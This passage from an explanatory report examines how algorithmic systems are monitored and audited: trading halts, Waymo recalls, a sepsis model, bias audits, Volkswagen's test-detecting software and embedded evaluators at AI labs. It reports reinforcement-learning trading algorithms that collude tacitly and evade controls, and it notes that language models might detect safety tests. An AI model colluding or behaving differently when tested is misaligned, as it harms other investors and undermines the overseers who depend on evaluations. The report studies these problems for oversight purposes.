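The SEC suggested another reason for the disappointing results in small stocks. When a stock didn't trade at the opening, the system used the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices as its reference, which could be far from a realistic price. The exchanges changed this in July 2016, and pauses fell. However, the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) shows that "straddle states" partly replaced them. In a straddle state, the best price on one side of the market is outside the bands, so nobody can trade at it, but the exchange doesn't pause trading. On an average day, 141 of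 these lasted at least five minutes, nearly five times the number of pauses in the earlier study. More than three-quarters of them had no trades. Counting only pauses would therefore overstate how much the change helped.

The SEC made the bands permanent in April 2019 with *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). It said that bands that are too wide let through trades at absurd prices, while bands that are too narrow interrupt trading when a price has good reason to move. Until then, the bands had been twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. The exchanges wanted to end this because a disproportionate number of erroneous trades happened in those minutes. Their data suggested that the change could quadruple limit states and pauses at the opening for ordinary stocks, but they expected traders to adapt their prices to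 the narrower bands. The SEC approved the change and asked for an analysis of whether traders adapted.

The narrower bands took effect on 24 February 2020, just as the pandemic hit the markets. In *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, Moise counted how often large stocks reached their lower band, at most once per day for each stock. At the opening, the number rose from 0 between January and the change to 384 between the change and the end of April. The pandemic, rather than the narrower bands, could explain the whole increase, because the number also rose from 2 to 525 outside the opening, where the bands for large stocks had stayed the same.

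### Trading halts in March 2020

Moise also found that prices reversed after 76% of single-stock pauses in large stocks and 79% in small ones during those four months, so most pauses came from a shortage of buyers or sellers rather than from news. The pauses may have protected people from trading at a bad price, or they may have interrupted a market that would have recovered by itself within a minute.

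Stocks that paused were harder to trade afterwards than stocks that came close to pausing. The gap between the price traders paid and the midpoint of the quoted buying and selling prices was wider, and prices of small stocks also became less efficient. The stocks that paused were probably in more trouble to begin with, so the pauses may not explain all of the difference. Moise concluded that circuit breakers had prevented market crashes during the pandemic, but the study can't establish this because it has no comparable market without them. Spatt (2023), a former SEC chief economist, praised the choice to study the pandemic because it triggered so many halts, but the turmoil also makes it hard to separate the effects of a halt from the effects of whatever caused it.

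A separate circuit breaker stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall triggers a second pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. MIT Sloan notes that the 7% limit was reached four times in ten days in March 2020. Research on these four halts is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices became more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after markets reopened, but that trading volume rose and investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, found that on average returns stabilised, trading costs fell and selling pressure eased after the halts.

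The two studies may disagree about costs because one measured them just after trading reopened and the other averaged them over a longer period. Thousands of stocks stopped trading at the same four moments, so the data in both studies are closer to four independent trials than to thousands. Nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt.

### Misconduct that stays within the limits

Knight's router and Citigroup's basket produced orders that were obviously too many or too large. A trading algorithm that learns by trial and error could harm the market with orders smaller than normal.

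Suppose two algorithms both correctly calculate that a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent, and for simplicity both pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Shares each buys | Remaining gap between price and value | Profit each makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 | $0.40 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 30,000 | $0.60 | $18,000 |
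| One holds back and the other doesn't | 30,000 and 45,000 | $0.45 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both algorithms earn more if both hold back, but each could then make an extra $2,250 by buying 45,000 shares. Holding back can last only if an algorithm that does this loses money later. Suppose each has learned to buy 40,000 shares for the next two rounds when the price rises more than expected. The algorithm that bought 45,000 shares then loses $2,000 in each of those rounds, and the $4,000 total is more than it gained. The algorithms don't need to send each other messages, because each can detect the other's extra buying from the price.

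*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes simulations in which trading algorithms learned to collude, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. The algorithms used reinforcement learning, so they tried different order sizes and gradually favoured those that had earned more. They learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, and they made higher profits at the expense of other investors. Prices also reflected the asset's true value less well.

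The researchers identified two ways this happens. When there is little random trading by others, the algorithms can learn to punish greed, as in the example. When there is a lot, the price is too noisy for that, but the algorithms can reach the same result through a shared flaw in how they learn. Profits from large orders vary more, so an algorithm that has bad luck with them may abandon them before learning that they pay well on average. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they all keep their orders small and profit as a result.

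Pre-trade controls would not catch this collusion. In the example, the colluding orders are 25% smaller than the competitive ones and move the price less, so they pass the limits on size, price and total exposure more easily. The algorithms would also pass conformance tests, and a firm that tested for profit would see good results. Surveillance staff who looked for messages between the firms wouldn't find any. Competition law is also hard to apply, because it usually requires some kind of agreement.

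Spoofing is also hard to stop with order limits, because each order can have an acceptable size and price and is abusive only because the trader plans to cancel it. A cap on messages might slow a spoofing algorithm, but it would also restrict honest traders who update their prices often. Surveillance is better suited to finding spoofing because it can examine a whole sequence of orders and cancellations, though other traders may already have lost money by then.

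The collusion result comes from simulations of simple algorithms that learned over very many rounds in a market whose rules never changed. Real markets change constantly and have many more participants, and either difference could prevent collusion or make it less stable. The simulations show that collusion without communication is possible, but not how common it is in real trading.

A firm could test for the problem before release by running several copies of its algorithm against one another in a simulated market and checking whether they trade less than competitors would. This would usefully add to the stress tests that RTS 6 already requires. But identical copies may learn to cooperate more easily than algorithms from different firms, so the test could raise false alarms. It could also miss collusion that arises only with a particular rival. Even exchanges and regulators, which see every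 firm's orders, would have to distinguish collusion from ordinary caution, since a trader who wants to limit risk also places smaller orders.

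## What does monitoring after release catch, and do the repairs hold?

Most monitoring after release, like the surveillance of trading, finds a problem only after it has caused some harm or risk. It can still prevent a lot of harm if it finds the fault early and the operator's response works. The best-documented evidence on these two conditions comes from hospitals and from Waymo, which issued at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

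### How monitoring raises an alarm

The simplest method is to collect incident reports from staff, customers and the public. A single report can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but only if someone notices the incident and reports it. Regulators therefore make some reports compulsory. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. The order does not cover traffic violations that don't lead to a crash.

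Operators can also compare a system's predictions with what later happened. If a hospital's software gives each of 1,000 patients a 7% risk of an illness, about 70 should develop it, and chance alone would rarely move the number outside the range 54 to 86. If 140 patients fall ill, the software is predicting about half the actual risk. But outcomes can take weeks to appear, and treatment can change them. A doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the illness, which makes the warning look false.

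A drift alarm on the inputs is faster because staff don't have to wait for outcomes. It compares this week's patients or roads with those in the training data and alerts staff when they differ too much. The alarm can't show whether accuracy has fallen, since a system may handle the new conditions well.

When incidents are rare, a weekly count is too noisy to reveal much, so statisticians often keep a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose a fleet normally has one incident a week of some kind. Each week, the operator updates the total *S* with the number of new incidents *x*:

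new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − 2),

and investigates when *S* reaches 4. Three weeks with 3, 4 and 3 incidents would take the total from 0 to 1, 3 and then 4. If the true rate stays at one a week, this alarm goes off by mistake about once in ten years. If the rate triples, the alarm takes 4.4 weeks on average. A simpler rule, which reacts to any week with five or more incidents, would take 5.4 weeks and raise about twice as many false alarms.

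Neither rule helps with incidents that nobody detects. If the operator finds only one incident in four, a tripled rate of three a week is recorded as an average of 0.75, which is below the alarm's baseline.

### Who noticed the school-bus fault

The federal files on the school-bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release make it possible to compare what Waymo knew with what outsiders found.

| Date | Event |
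|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's field monitoring detects a car passing a bus; on the same day, a Waymo car passes a bus in Atlanta and the media later report it |
| 25 September – 14 November | Police and other authorities issue 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
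| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair |
| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 passings and demands a halt during school hours |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which the company files on 10 December |
| 12 January 2026 | A repaired car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it wrong advice |
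| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the repair worked |

Waymo's monitoring found the fault, but outsiders also found it independently. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about the Atlanta car, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The regulator thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, because the fleet drove so many miles each week.

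In Austin, the school district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. Staff found the violations only when the Atlanta case prompted them to review video from the buses' stop-arm cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, and a city without them could have had just as many violations and recorded none.

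The counts also measure different things. Waymo told NHTSA that it had traced 12 citations to one software behaviour. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) counts 19 passings in one city, whatever their cause. That count begins with the school year in August, before most cars had the faulty release, so the release may not explain all 19.

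### Why cars kept passing buses after the repair

The district complained that five of the 19 passings came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. This is weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing the updates until 17 November and some of those cars may still have had the old software.

Later cases are harder to explain away. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, a district official said in FOX Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. That month the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars, which was too short to show that failures are rare. Two or three more violations followed, an official said in School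 Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The Independent reported that the district had counted 24 alleged violations by mid-January. That is five more than about eight weeks earlier, or roughly one per school week excluding holidays, compared with the 1.5 a week the district had calculated in November. With so few cases, the whole difference could be due to chance.

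The immediate cause of the school bus passing on 12 January was different from the one Waymo had fixed. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the empty car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

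The car correctly stopped for the bus, but a person's mistake during a run-time check then led it to pass the bus, which was a violation. Even a perfect repair would not have prevented this. To tell whether a repair has held, investigators therefore need to know the cause of each later incident as well as the number of incidents.

Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after the repair, but that doesn't by itself show that the repair failed. The fleet was growing, and it had much more time to encounter school buses after the repair than before it. If the cars met five times as many stopped buses after the repair, for example, the number of incidents could have risen even if the rate per bus fell.

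| Share of incidents after the repair | Change in incidents per bus encountered |
|---|---|
| 60% | 70% lower |
| 83% | No change |
| 90% | 80% higher |

All three shares are majorities. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which examined the regulator's filing, reports that the total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders can't work out which row is closest. But a repair that had worked well would have left few incidents of this kind. If the fix proves inadequate, NHTSA's inquiry can lead to a new or wider recall.

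The regulator, NHTSA, may be able to do the calculation itself. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, how the company first learned of each incident and what part remote workers had played.

The same figures would help to test Waymo's claim, reported by Axios, that the repaired cars handle school buses better than human drivers. Cameras in Austin record about 7,000 illegal passings a year by all drivers, down from 10,000 to 12,000, according to School Transportation News. Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of these, but that doesn't prove the claim, because they also make up a tiny share of the city's traffic.

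### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on California's highways. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs that closed a ramp and drove into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

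On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company found that the software had either not recognised the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo's repair included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

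More cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. The last three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident that week, a car appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway.

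California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), that the repeated incursions were an "imminent hazard" and had come after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets. Later that month, it recalled 4,488 vehicles, with a halt to freeway driving as the interim remedy.

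The recall lists no incident before 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo resumed freeway driving. A reviewer in September who looked only at closed-lane incidents might well have judged the June repair a success. The number of freeway closures the cars had met in that time would have been a better guide to whether the repair worked than the number of weeks.

These incidents also came in groups, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a closure that confuses one car will probably confuse the next. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how many different situations the software can't handle. Monitoring could be unusually helpful here, because a system that blocked a stretch of road to the rest of the fleet as soon as one car entered a closed lane could protect workers from the cars behind it. That would work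 only if the cars arrived far enough apart for someone to react.

### Repairing the software or restricting its use

Restricting an algorithm's use is usually much faster than repairing it, because nobody has to find the cause of the failure first. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its weather rules and maps that same day to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding.

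| Fault and first event | Time to restriction | Time to first repaired car | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 22 September 2025 | No restriction | 44 days | More passings |
| Flooded roads, 20 April 2026 | Same day | No repair ready by 11 May | Wider suspension in May |
| Construction zones in the Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | 1 day | 29 days | More incidents from 1 October |
| Closed freeway lanes, 1 October 2026 | 41 days | No repair ready by 30 November | Freeway service still paused |

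A fast response isn't enough, as the flooding case shows. NHTSA acknowledged that recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. Later in May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. The April limits had apparently not kept every car out of floodwater.

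How well a ban works depends largely on how easily the operator can define what to avoid. A car can find every freeway on its map, so a ban on freeways is simple to enforce. A ban on roads that may flood requires an accurate forecast and an accurate map of low-lying places. If either is wrong, the car again depends on the same software that drove into the water.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., a halt that would have been easy to apply by this standard. The January passing happened at 7:55 a.m., within those hours. In the e-mail *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to. Waymo refused to stop, arguing that its repair was sufficient.

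There is a reasonable argument for refusing the halt. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 1.3 fewer airbag crashes per million miles than human drivers on city streets. If the halt had moved a million miles of trips to human drivers, it might have caused one or two such crashes to prevent passings that had not injured anyone. But this assumes that people would have driven instead of walking, taking a bus or staying at home. It also leaves out the small chance, at each passing, of a car hitting a child, which would be catastrophic. A halt of a few weeks, until someone independent had checked the repair, would have had much smaller drawbacks than a permanent one.

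A restriction also stops the operator from learning how a repair performs in normal service. Waymo is dealing with this by continuing to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It must satisfy the state that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways without a specialist.

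California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. The car doesn't have to recognise a fire or a police operation, but someone has to declare the zone before the car gets there.

### The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

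Driving faults such as these are fairly visible to cameras and witnesses, but the effects of a wrong medical prediction can look like ordinary illness. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors want to treat within hours. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, sold hospitals a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when it was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it before researchers published a large independent test.

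Wong, Otles and colleagues carried out that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores with patients' records for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The results below are for an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
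|---|---|---|---|
| Model would have raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, yet it would have raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts would have been right. If staff had re-examined a patient after every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to examine 109 patients to find one case. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged, so it would have added little to what staff already knew.

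It was also much less accurate overall than Epic's documents suggested. Given one random patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do. Tuning the threshold could have reduced misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse, but it could not have changed the 63%.

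*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain the gap. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they used scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Monitoring that compared predictions with outcomes over the whole stay would have made the model look accurate.

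The pandemic then provided a clear case of drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) compared the weeks before and after the first Covid patients arrived. Sepsis alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. An alarm on the model's inputs or alert rate would have detected this within days, but it could not have shown how many of the extra alerts were wrong, since Covid patients were often very ill. Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020.

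Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the weaknesses that the researchers had found, but each hospital may now have a slightly different model. A good result at one hospital is then weaker evidence that the model works at another, so each would need to monitor its own version.

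### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) were recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

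AI medical devices without reported clinical validation, meaning a test of performance on patients or their data, were more likely to be recalled. Most AI devices reach the American market through a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to an existing device, often without a new trial on patients. The link is plausible because a trial could have found the kind of faults that appear within months of release.

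A link between validation and fewer recalls doesn't prove that validation prevents them. Makers that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways, and a trial of a few hundred patients would still miss rare errors. Recalls also depend on how many people use a device and how closely anyone is watching it. Publicly traded companies made just over half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but they are probably also used in more hospitals, and large companies have staff to investigate complaints. A device that only a few clinics use could make the same errors for years without a recall.

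## Do outside audits change the systems they examine?

In an outside audit, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model, and Epic overhauled it the following year. But many audits lead to no changes, and when a company does make a change, it may have been planning to anyway. How much an auditor can find depends largely on their access.

Auditors without special access can test a system with made-up users. For example, they might send a hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Academics or campaigners usually do this work, choosing the target and raising the money themselves. The company does not control the result, but the auditors see only what a user sees.

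An auditor who can examine records and code may also learn why a system fails and what happened to real people. Someone, such as the company, a customer or a court, has to grant that access and may attach conditions. Funding for the audit can come from a research grant, a regulator or the company itself.

In an assurance audit, the auditor checks a company's claims against a fixed standard and gives an opinion, as accountants do with company accounts. The company normally chooses and pays the auditor.

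### Face analysis, before and after

The clearest evidence of change comes from an outside test, *Gender Shades* (2018). Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that classifies faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. AI News reported that Microsoft's software correctly classified every lighter-skinned man but only 79.2% of darker-skinned women.

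The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. All three had released new versions by the end of June. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
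|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

For darker-skinned women, the error rate fell by 93% at Microsoft, 88% at Face++ and 51% at IBM. These changes are too large to be due to chance, even though the photographs included only about 270 of these women. The companies did not have the researchers' set of photographs, so they could not have trained their software on it.

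The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody tested their products in 2017. Amazon's error rate could have fallen by as many percentage points as IBM's, from 49% to 31%, and still have been the highest in August 2018. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, and the largest improvements were for the group it had highlighted, which is better evidence that the audit caused the changes.

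The independent re-test was a useful check on IBM's own figures. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, about a fifth of what the researchers measured, but it had counted only the answers in which its software had at least 99% confidence.

The improvement may not have spread to other tasks. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon also updated its product after a public audit. Both Amazon's and Microsoft's software then had smaller gaps between groups in gender classification than in the other tasks tested. This suggests companies mainly fix what auditors publicly measure. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African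 American faces than for white ones.

None of these studies measured harm, such as how many people the police wrongly stopped because of a false match. IBM withdrew its product in 2020 and Amazon paused police use of its own, which probably prevented some harm. But both companies acted during nationwide protests against racism, so their decisions can't be attributed to the audits alone.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

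Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had much deeper access for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. A large hospital gave them its patients' risk scores and medical records. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the extra care automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

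This happened because the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated that as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

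A test with made-up patients would probably have missed the bias too, because the software did not use race as an input and would have given identical scores to two patients who differed only in race. The researchers found the bias because they could compare the scores with real patients' health.

They then trained new versions on the hospital's data. When they changed the target from total cost to the number of active chronic illnesses, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk scores. A version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

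This is strong evidence that changing the target reduces the bias, because both versions scored the same patients. But the 84% figure was calculated from stored records, so it doesn't measure any change in the care patients received. No published follow-up appears to show how many hospitals adopted a corrected version or whether more Black patients got help as a result.

### New York's hiring law

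New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to make bias audits of automated hiring tools routine. Employers that use these tools must publish a new audit each year, and either the employer or the tool's supplier chooses and pays the auditor.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The 373 employers where the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely decide the outcome or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has wrongly exempted itself.

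The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, also struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported this in a December 2025 review of the department's first two years of enforcement, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

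DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits but would not by itself make the tools fairer.

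One reason is the test that the law prescribes, in which the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum for the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The city's guidance lets a supplier pool data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that pooling can hide differences between jobs, as in this invented example.

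| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 140 of 500 (28%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 1.39 |

Women do worse than men in each job, but the pooled figures make men look disadvantaged, because most women applied for the job that was easier to get.

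Even an accurate audit may change nothing because, as Groves noted, an employer doesn't have to correct or drop a biased tool. Publishing an audit can still lead a company to change its system if readers have some power over the company, as when Microsoft's customers could switch to a competitor with a lower error rate. A job applicant who reads that a tool is biased can usually only decide not to apply. An employer with bad results also has a reason to keep them private, since the fine for a first violation is at most $500 and a published audit could help an applicant sue for discrimination. Published audits may therefore show better results than average.

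Nobody seems to have measured whether selection rates became more equal after the law took effect. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how the tools affect employees, so the city may soon know more.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Another weakness of an audit against a fixed standard is that the company knows the test in advance. American regulators measured cars' emissions in a laboratory, on rollers, with a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected this test from data such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them in ordinary driving.

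The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads. In 2013, engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them through cities, on highways and up mountains. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed the team's laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments and driving conditions were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

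The university published its findings in May 2014, but the cheating continued for more than a year. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator then tested repaired cars, including on the road, and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat.

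The road measurements exposed the problem, but the company told the truth only under pressure from a regulator that could block its sales. The regulator's re-test was also essential, because the first recall might otherwise have closed the case. Auditors face a similar difficulty with a language model that detects safety tests, even if nobody programmed it to behave differently when tested.

### Auditors inside AI companies

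Outside evaluators used to test most language models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do serious harm inside the company while staff are still developing it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work in their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ considerably.

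| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Sensitive information in preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
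| What the evaluator can say about those limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and that Transluce accepts no payment for the work. The pilot's results about internal models cannot be published, even though they cover some of the risks that Apollo Research considers most serious, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

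Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

METR's first reports under its new arrangement were subject to limits on publication. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it disagreed on one point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic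 had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

METR's work has had some effect on what Anthropic publishes. After reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version along the lines they had discussed. However, a better risk report reduces harm only if somebody then trains, restricts or monitors a model differently.

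In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, but they have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

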